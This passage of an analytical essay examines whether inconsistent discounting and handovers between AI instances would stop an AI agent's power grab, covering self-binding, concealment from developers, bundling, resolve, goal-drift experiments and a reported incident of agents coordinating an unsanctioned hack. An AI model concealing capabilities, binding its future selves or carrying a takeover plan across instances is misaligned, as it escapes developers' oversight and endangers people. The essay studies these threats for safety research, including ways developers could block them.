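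The agent may be able to bind its later self without modifying itself. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce the later self's intelligence, resources or information. The weakened self would know what its more capable earlier self had wanted, and might follow that self's instructions for fear of making a worse decision alone. They acknowledge that this is dangerous, and that it fails if the later self will face too many situations for the earlier one to foresee. A power grab probably involves many such situations and requires a capable agent at the end. But an agent that binds itself by other means still completes its plan, so this possibility doesn't support the claim that inconsistency would stop it.

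Concealment is a more serious obstacle. An AI system planning to turn against its developers might hide its ability to modify itself until it was strong enough to resist them, and its discounting would remain inconsistent until then. If escaping human supervision is the hardest part of a power grab, the agent would have to do it while its discounting is still inconsistent. Of the six reasons, this one most strongly supports the claim that inconsistency could stop a power grab. It doesn't apply if the agent can modify itself secretly, and even an agent that can't may still use other forms of commitment that look innocent.

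The change might also take time that the agent could spend on something better. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, a superintelligent system hesitates to spend even a few nanoseconds changing its preferences, because the expansion of the universe puts more resources out of reach at every moment. But that system has already escaped human control, and a brief delay would seldom matter to one that hasn't.

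Finally, Miller and Yampolskiy point out that the formula needs a measure of elapsed time, and that under relativity, clocks run differently at high speeds and in strong gravity. A later self might travel near a black hole to change its weights. This doesn't matter for a power grab on Earth, where clocks drift apart by far less than a second a year. A faulty count is a more ordinary version of the problem. If something reset m to 0 on Tuesday, the agent would again value the options at 16 and 15 and take the one worth 16.

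All six reasons matter less for an agent with a very strong motive, because it doesn't need to bind itself. In a task with a finite number of steps, a sophisticated planner completes any plan whose payoff is at least b times its lowest cost (see the previous section).

### Treating many choices as one

An agent may be able to stick to a long plan without restricting or changing itself. The psychologist George Ainslie proposed that people resist temptation by *bundling*, or choosing between whole series of actions instead of single ones. A smoker deciding only whether to have this cigarette may well have it, but he may refuse it if he sees the choice as whether to go on smoking.

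The hyperbolic agent with weights 1/(1 + t) takes 16 today over 30 tomorrow. Suppose it will face the same choice again in ten days and treats the two choices as one. Taking the early reward both times is worth 16 + 16/11, or about 17.45. Waiting both times is worth 30/2 + 30/12, or 17.5, so the agent waits.

| Choices in the bundle, ten days apart | Always take the 16 | Always wait for the 30 |
|---|---|---|
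| 1 | 16 | 15 |
| 2 | 17.45 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 18.22 | 18.86 |

Bundling works because the agent already prefers to wait when a choice is still distant, and enough of those preferences can outweigh today's temptation. An exponential agent gains nothing from bundling, because if it prefers the 16 today, it also prefers the 16 in ten days. Adding choices to the bundle only strengthens its original preference.

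Bundling could also get an agent to take the hard last step of a power grab. With β = 1/2, a step that loses 20 now and gains 35 later is worth 17.5 − 20 = −2.5. If the agent expects to face a similar step later, that step is worth (35 − 20)/2 = 7.5 to it now. Together they are worth 5, so an agent that treats the two steps as one choice carries on. However, this requires the agent to expect a similar choice later, and a single attempt to seize power may have no equivalent. The agent would then have to bundle the attempt with hard steps in its other projects.

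Bundling depends on a link between the choices, but taking the 16 today doesn't force the agent to take it in ten days. People may treat a lapse as a sign that they will lapse again, because they don't fully know their own willpower. A sophisticated planner that already predicts its later choices correctly learns nothing from today's choice, so it has no reason to bundle the two.

People can strengthen the link by making a resolution. *A Nobel Winner Can Help You Keep Your Resolutions* quotes Schelling as saying that breaking a New Year's resolution also damages a person's confidence and spoils the whole year, or "at least one can try to make it so". The article adds that these consequences are often too weak to stop people from breaking their resolutions, as the number of broken ones shows.

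### Keeping to a plan against one's preferences

Some philosophers think that a rational agent can simply carry out its plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes David Gauthier and Edward McClennen's idea of *resolute choice*. In their view, an agent is rational if it follows the decision method that best serves its concerns overall, even if that sometimes means taking an action that serves those concerns worse than another would.

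Gauthier and McClennen apply this to a puzzle invented by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would be paid in the morning and could keep the money whether or not you drank. By the afternoon you would have no reason to drink. But if you foresee that, you cannot intend to drink, so you don't get the money. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that a person who did well to adopt the plan should drink the toxin. Many philosophers find that absurd.

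The case for resolve is weaker when an agent's discounting changes. The person with the toxin is better off at every stage for being resolute, because a million dollars outweighs a day's illness. In the choice between 16 and 30, resolve gains 2 by Monday's weights but loses 1 by Tuesday's. Tuesday's self may have no reason to accept that loss for a benefit that only Monday's self wanted. It does have a reason if the same resolve will also govern another such choice in ten days, because the two choices together then favour waiting by Tuesday's own weights, as in the bundling example.

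Michael Bratman observes that people rely on plans to achieve anything complex. He argues that a rational agent is under some pressure to keep to a plan unless there is a problem with it, and that it should consider how it will regard its choice when the plan is over. An agent that takes the 16 on Tuesday will regret on Wednesday that it didn't wait for the 30. Bratman's test therefore favours waiting, which leaves the agent with nothing to regret.

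By the same test, an agent would have a reason to finish a power grab if only discounting stood in its way. Afterwards, the last step's cost of 20 would be in the past and the agent would have the payoff of 35. But if the agent hesitated because it objected to harming people, it might expect to regret finishing, and Bratman's test would then give it a reason to stop. Bratman also allows that regret is sometimes misguided, so the test has exceptions.

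Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolve is as important as these philosophers suppose. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web can always browse for one more second without missing the deadline. She can finish the memo without stopping at a planned moment, as long as she works often enough when she would rather be browsing. An AI agent could similarly complete a long series of small tasks without ever making a firm commitment. It would not have this flexibility with a single decisive step, which it either takes or does not.

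### Is resolve irrational?

Strotz wrote that it is not rational to keep following a plan merely because it used to be the best one. If he is right, a rational agent whose preferences have changed will drop its plan unless it has bound itself to carry it out.

But Strotz also thought it rational for today's self to try to control tomorrow's. An agent that can make itself resolute in advance may therefore have good reason to do so, even if each later act of resolve is irrational by the standards of the self that performs it. In some of his later work, Bratman avoids this difficulty by suggesting that a plan can put rational pressure on an agent to change its present preferences. The agent would then bring its preferences back into line with the plan instead of acting against them.

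The habits an AI system acquires in training matter more for predicting its behavior than the dispute about rationality does. Developers can reward persistence without settling whether it is rational. A system trained this way might keep following a plan after its preferences shift, simply because it has learned to follow plans. Whether the habit would extend to a plan that nobody assigned is an open question.

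### What each method needs

Developers could deny an AI system some of these methods much more easily than others.

| Method | What the agent needs | How people could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an option | Control over its later circumstances | Restore the option |
| Setting a penalty | Something to lose, and someone or something to impose the loss | Refuse to enforce the penalty |
| Fixing its discount weights | Access to its own goals and a reliable count of time | Restrict access to its parameters |
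| Weakening its later self | Control over that self's resources or information | Restrict access to these too |
| Bundling | Similar choices ahead, and a belief that today's choice is a sign of later ones | Make each assignment separate |
| Resolve | A record or memory of the plan, and a habit of keeping to plans | Erase the record or change the training |

External commitment usually depends on other people. Schelling stresses that friends, firms and laws can help or hinder self-control, and he asks which side a bystander should take when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. He finds the answer easy in many cases. In the film of *Moby Dick*, for example, Captain Ahab begs the sailors not to cauterise the stump of his leg, but they hold him down and he bears them no grudge afterwards.

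People who learned of an agent's plan to seize power would want to prevent it, so they would side with the later self that wanted to stop. They could cancel a penalty, restore an option that the agent had removed, or make it easy for the agent to give up. Asking people to help bind it would also risk revealing the plan. The agent might use automatic mechanisms or other AI systems instead, but its developers could still look for signs that it was trying to limit its own future choices.

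Bundling and resolve are harder to prevent, since an agent can use them without special access or an accomplice. Developers could erase an agent's records between tasks, but that would also make it worse at long projects. To remove resolve, they would have to train an agent to drop its work whenever it would rather do something else, and few customers would want such an agent.

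## Plans handed from one AI instance to the next

An AI agent built on a language model may not be a single continuous agent. Each running copy of the model, called an *instance*, starts from text its operators supply and stops when its task ends or it runs out of room for more text. A longer project has to pass from one instance to the next through notes, files or a saved conversation. The agent's later selves are then separate copies with the same parameters, and their only information about the earlier work comes from that record.

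### Three ways a handover can fail

Suppose a different instance runs on each of three days. Tuesday's instance can use some computing time to make 16 units of progress towards a goal that day, or save it so that Wednesday's instance can make 30. Monday's instance can only leave a note with its advice.

If each instance discounts hyperbolically from its own start, with the weights 1/(1 + t), the preference reversal returns. Monday's instance values using the computing time at 8 and waiting at 10, so it advises waiting. Tuesday's instance values them at 16 and 15, so it uses the computing time. This is true time inconsistency, but between two copies of a model. The copies have the same goals and differ only in how much weight they give to a day's delay.

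Tuesday's instance might instead have a different goal. Researchers call an agent's departure from its original objective *goal drift*. For example, the instance may have become absorbed in a side task that needs the computing time on Tuesday, and may see little value in Wednesday's progress. It would have had the same preference however far away Tuesday was, so Tuesday getting closer doesn't explain its choice.

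Or each instance might care only about what happens during its own run. Tuesday's instance would then give no weight to Wednesday's progress. Monday's instance would give no weight to progress on either day, so it would have no reason to write a note.

| What the instances care about | Monday's values for 16 and 30 | Tuesday's values for 16 and 30 | Tuesday's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, discounted from each instance's start | 8 and 10 | 16 and 15 | Use it now |
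| Different goals (for example) | 16 and 30 | 16 and 5 | Use it now |
| Only their own runs | 0 and 0 | 16 and 0 | Use it now |
| Same goal, no discounting | 16 and 30 | 16 and 30 | Wait |

An observer who saw only Tuesday's choice could not tell why the handover failed, but a larger prize for waiting would help distinguish the cases. If waiting brought 40 units instead of 30, the hyperbolic instance would value those units at 20 and wait. An instance that had drifted would wait only if the extra progress served its new goal. An instance that cared only about its own run would not wait for any prize, however large.

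A present-biased agent will take a last step that lowers its immediate utility by c if the later reward is at least c/β. An instance that cares only about its own run in effect has a β of 0 for rewards that arrive after the run ends, so no finite reward is enough. If the reward arrives during the last instance's run, that instance has a reason to finish the plan, but its predecessors had no reason to bring the plan that far.

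Such an instance might pass a plan along anyway. If training has rewarded it for completing whatever task its notes describe, it could do its part of the plan as its current task without caring how the plan ends. The foresight would then come from the notes, as it comes from the overseer in the short-sighted training that Farquhar and colleagues proposed.

### Dividing the work into shorter runs

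A present-biased instance might treat its whole run as the present. Suppose a plan takes 50 units of effort, split equally among the instances, and the payoff comes after the last one stops. Each instance counts effort in its own run double and gives later effort and the payoff their ordinary weight. By the rule for a chain of steps, the plan needs a payoff of 50 plus the effort of one run. That is 100 with one instance, 60 with five, and 51 with fifty.

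Splitting a plan among many short-lived instances therefore weakens the effect of present bias. But it also adds handovers, and the goal can change or get lost at each one.

Careful handovers take effort too. Suppose the plan is worth 100 to the present instance if its successor carries on and nothing otherwise. Hasty notes give a 90% chance that the successor will carry on, while thorough notes take 6 units of effort and raise the chance to 99%. A consistent agent would write the thorough notes, since they add 9 to the plan's expected value. A present-biased instance with β = 1/2 would value that gain at only 4.5 and leave hasty notes, so its bias could end the plan without any instance deciding to give up.

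### When instances want the same thing

Instances that agree on the value of each dated outcome and don't discount are consistent over time. Each gives every date a weight of 1, so their lists of weights are identical and pass Lattimore and Hutter's test. If Monday's instance prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, so does every other instance, whenever it runs. An instance that takes over the plan therefore ranks the options the same way as the one before it.

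Exponential discounting also passes the test, even if each instance measures delay from its own start. Very impatient instances may never begin a long plan, but the passage of time alone will not make them disagree.

However, the outcomes must be the same for every instance. "The laboratory develops the drug" describes one outcome, whichever instance brings it about. But if the goal is "I control the laboratory" and "I" means the copy now running, the outcome is different for each instance, so two copies with identically worded goals would be rivals.

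A goal that refers to the agent itself depends on what counts as the same agent over time. An instance might identify with its own process, which ends when the run ends. It might identify with the model's parameters, in which case a fresh copy would continue it but a newer model would not. Or it might identify with the project and its records, in which case it could accept even a successor built on another model. A purely impersonal goal avoids the problem. An agent that wants a disease cured only needs to know whether its successor will keep working on the cure.

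An AI instance might want power as a means to an impersonal goal, as in the usual argument from instrumental convergence, and then it doesn't matter which copy holds the power. But if the instance wants to be in control itself, a payoff that reaches a later copy may be worth nothing to it.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Whether a model's instances care about what happens after they stop depends partly on training. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith defines the *incentivized episode* as the time horizon that training directly pressures a model to care about. He describes *schemers*, systems that would fake good behaviour in training to gain power, as having goals that extend beyond the episode.

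By this definition, an episode can be much longer than a run. Suppose a developer trains a model on month-long projects, has a hundred instances work on each in turn, and rewards all of them according to the final result. Each instance runs for only a few hours, but the incentivized episode lasts a month. Training then favours instances that make sacrifices for later ones. If the developer instead scores each run on its own result, nothing in training teaches instances to do this.

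A developer who wants agents to manage long projects has an obvious reason to reward them for the final result. This would remove the most complete obstacle to a plan involving many instances, but only if the plan fits within the month. Carlsmith also asks whether models would develop longer-term goals than training encourages. In this example, a power grab would need such goals if it took ten years, but not if it took a month.

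An AI instance that cares only about its own run has an extreme form of impatience. If this impatience prevents a power grab, it does so because no instance plans that far ahead, not because preferences change over time.

### Is there a reason to pass on a goal?

An instance whose goal extends beyond its own run seems to have a reason to make sure its successor shares that goal. Omohundro and others have argued that almost any capable agent would protect its goals this way. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require it.

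They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual argument that AI systems will protect their goals relies only on means-rationality. But they argue that an agent does not violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because once it no longer has the goal, it is no longer required to pursue it.

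The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. On the "wide-scope" reading of rationality, it doesn't follow that he ought to kill the rival. Rationality requires only that he do one of three things: intend to kill the rival, revise his belief, or give up his intention to stay in power. But if he can change neither the belief nor the intention to stay in power, he can comply only by intending to kill the rival. An AI system with a goal it could not alter would be in that position.

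A critic in an online discussion of the timing problem makes the main objection by adapting the paper's example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. By the paper's reasoning, Marian isn't irrational on either day if she doesn't press it. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she must keep the goal to get one.

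Southan and his co-authors anticipated this reply. They agree that an agent normally may not deprive itself of means it will need later, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. By the time Marian leaves the wall unpainted, painting it is no longer her goal, so she never fails at a goal she has. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in neglecting a necessary means, whether or not the agent fails while it still has the goal. This seems right for an agent that wants the wall to be blue, but less clearly so for one that merely wants to succeed at whatever its goal is at the time.

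Other participants express the difference with formulas. Let V₀ be the agent's present utility function and Vₜ its utility function at time t. An agent that adds up V₀ over all future states has a reason to protect its present goal, because it judges the future by that goal, while an agent that adds up Vₜ has no such reason. Southan says that the paper assumes neither kind of agent. He suggests that an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it will have dropped the goal by then.

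He also concedes that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it can be perfectly rational, and that an AI system might protect its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. These concessions cover most of what matters for predicting behaviour. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an agent's desires are selected at random, instrumental rationality biases its choices towards preserving them. Both claims could be true, because a bias is weaker than a requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which cites both works as criticism of instrumental convergence, adds that agents may have several goals, and that something that helps with one of them, such as staying in operation, need not be best for the whole set. An instance could likewise value a long plan and still prefer to spend its last hour on its assigned task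 instead of on notes for its successor.

Handovers between instances complicate the timing problem, because the exception covers only an agent's own goal. If each instance is a separate agent, the outgoing one keeps its goal until it stops, and its successor's goal is a means to achieving it. Failing to pass the goal on would then be ordinary carelessness about means, like failing to brief a colleague. If all the instances together are one agent, losing the goal is a change in that agent's own ends, which Southan and his co-authors would not call irrational.

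*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) analyses agents whose goals may change, without settling what rationality requires. It defines a goal as a reward function together with a discount factor, so changing either one changes the goal. The best policy for the present goal takes into account that the agent will pursue the new goal after a change. The solution is therefore an equilibrium among the policies for all the goals, much like the equilibrium among a sophisticated planner's selves. An AI instance that reasoned this way would consider its successor's likely goal and choose a plan that could still work under that goal, rather than assume that the successor would follow its notes.

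The paper aims to design goals that let developers make such changes. It calls a goal *corrigible* if guaranteeing that the goal would survive updates made through the proper channels would never change the agent's best actions. An instance with such a goal would have no reason to resist an update, and a developer could end its plan by changing its successor's goal.

### Drift in a stock-trading simulation

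Researchers can measure how well language models keep a goal over a long run. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a portfolio for an imaginary firm, Apex Capital. They instructed each agent at the start either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks forced it to choose between the two.

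In the main test, the agent traded for 30 simulated quarters while messages pushed it towards the other goal. The messages included news of more successful competitors and complaints from employees and investors, but none directly told the agent to change its goal. Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing the share of its budget that the agent invested as instructed with the share in an undisturbed run. If the share was 80% in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test, for example, the drift score was 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each setting.

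When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the agent's goal was to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal", and to ignore the other one, reduced drift significantly in every case. With this instruction, the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. All four models drifted to some extent.

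In another test, which is closer to a plan for gaining power, the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily as a step towards the other, for instance by making money until the fund reached a certain size before cutting emissions. The longer it spent on the temporary goal, the more it drifted from the original one afterwards. Arike and colleagues connect this with *intrinsification*, in which an AI system adopts something useful, such as money or power, as a permanent objective.

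Drift of that kind would not prevent a power grab. Suppose the first instance wants resources in order to cure a disease, and the next twenty do nothing but gather resources. The twenty-second reads a long record of gathering resources and may continue to pursue power this way, even though the original purpose has been lost. Arike and colleagues found that drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the record became longer, as one would expect if an agent were imitating its own past behavior.

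### Taking over from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With the strengthened instructions, they found essentially no drift in any of these models over 30 quarters, though GPT-4o mini still drifted.

They then tested something very like a handover. GPT-4o mini traded for 30 quarters and drifted from its goal of maximising profit. A newer model then took over, with the same instructions and the full record in its context. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

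A harder version included a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini minimised emissions for 32 quarters, as instructed, then continued for another ten when it should have gone back to pursuing profit. When newer models took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old, low-emission ones, although their instructions covered the entire budget. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, even though the models had identified the correct goal. It looks more like neglecting inherited holdings than changing goals.

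In another test, the same model produced the whole record. It pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers silently replaced the instructions at the top with instructions to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. The reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched.

This result counts against the idea that a new instance breaks a plan. The models that failed were following their predecessor's example instead of their current instructions. If the predecessor had been pursuing power, the same tendency would have kept the plan going after a developer ordered something else. A record can therefore preserve a goal or corrupt it, depending on what the earlier instances did.

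Menon and colleagues also observe that agents' inability to hold on to a goal for long currently limits the danger from deceptive ones, and that agents that resist drift would lack this limit. An inherited record had a quite different effect in a simulated emergency room, where the agent ranked patients for treatment, than in the trading simulation.

None of these experiments tests time inconsistency. The agents changed course under pressure from messages or examples in the record, not because a burden or reward had come closer. Researchers also assigned the goals in a prompt, and a goal acquired in training might be harder to change. The newest model Menon and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1, is well behind the strongest ones available in October 2026.

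### How many handovers a plan can survive

Even if each handover is reliable, a plan with enough of them can fail. If each handover succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and a single failure ends the plan, a plan with n handovers survives with probability qⁿ.

| Chance that each handover succeeds | 10 handovers | 50 handovers | 200 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
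| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A small improvement in reliability matters a great deal. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time, a plan with 50 handovers will very likely fail, while at 99% it will probably succeed. This compounding risk of failure is the best argument that long plans are fragile, and it doesn't depend on discounting. But it relies on two assumptions that may well be false.

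One assumption is that a failed handover ends the plan, but an instance that ignores its notes and does something else leaves them in place, and the next instance may follow them. Suppose each attempt at a handover succeeds 95% of the time. If failures only delayed the plan, 50 successful handovers would take about 53 attempts on average. If instead 4.5% of attempts only delay the plan and 0.5% end it for good, perhaps because the instance reports it to the developer, the plan gets through all 50 handovers about 77% of the time, compared with 8% when every failure is final.

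The other assumption is that instances decide independently. Instances of one model share the same parameters, so they tend to decide alike in similar situations. Suppose that in half of all models every instance carries on with the plan, while in the other half each instance carries on 90% of the time. An observer who doesn't know which kind of model is running should give the first handover a 95% chance of success. But the plan has about a 50% chance of surviving 50 handovers, because the first kind of model always finishes and the second almost never does. In the extreme case, where every instance carries on in 95% of models and none does in the rest, the plan's chance of surviving all 50 handovers is 95%.

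Any uncertainty of this sort makes a long unbroken run more likely than the table shows, provided that the average for a single handover stays the same. This is because each success is evidence that the model is of the reliable kind, which is also the reasoning behind Sozou's result about unknown risks. In the example, the chance that every instance will carry on rises from 50% to 74% after ten successful handovers.

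How similarly copies behave depends on what they read. Menon and colleagues found that most models behaved very differently from one run to the next after taking over a drifted record, and that minor changes in the record could alter the outcome. An instance in the middle of a plan reads a different record from the one before it, so its decision may differ too. In real handovers, the decisions of successive instances are probably partly correlated. If a developer replaces the model partway through, the parameters change as well, and the success of earlier handovers is weaker evidence that the next one will succeed.

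Similarity between copies can also make a plan more likely to fail. Suppose three copies are available at each handover, and the plan survives if at least one of them continues it. If each copy decides independently and has a 95% chance of continuing, the plan has a more than 99% chance of surviving 50 handovers. If all three always make the same decision, the extra copies don't help, and the chance is 8% again. And if the model's parameters dispose it to refuse a step, such as openly harming people, another copy will probably refuse too.

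Unlike successive instances, copies that run at the same time can encourage and correct one another. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents joined in a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, coordinating for several days on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR. Because this episode involved concurrent agents and lasted only days, it is weak evidence about whether successive instances would keep making sacrifices for a plan that lasted months.
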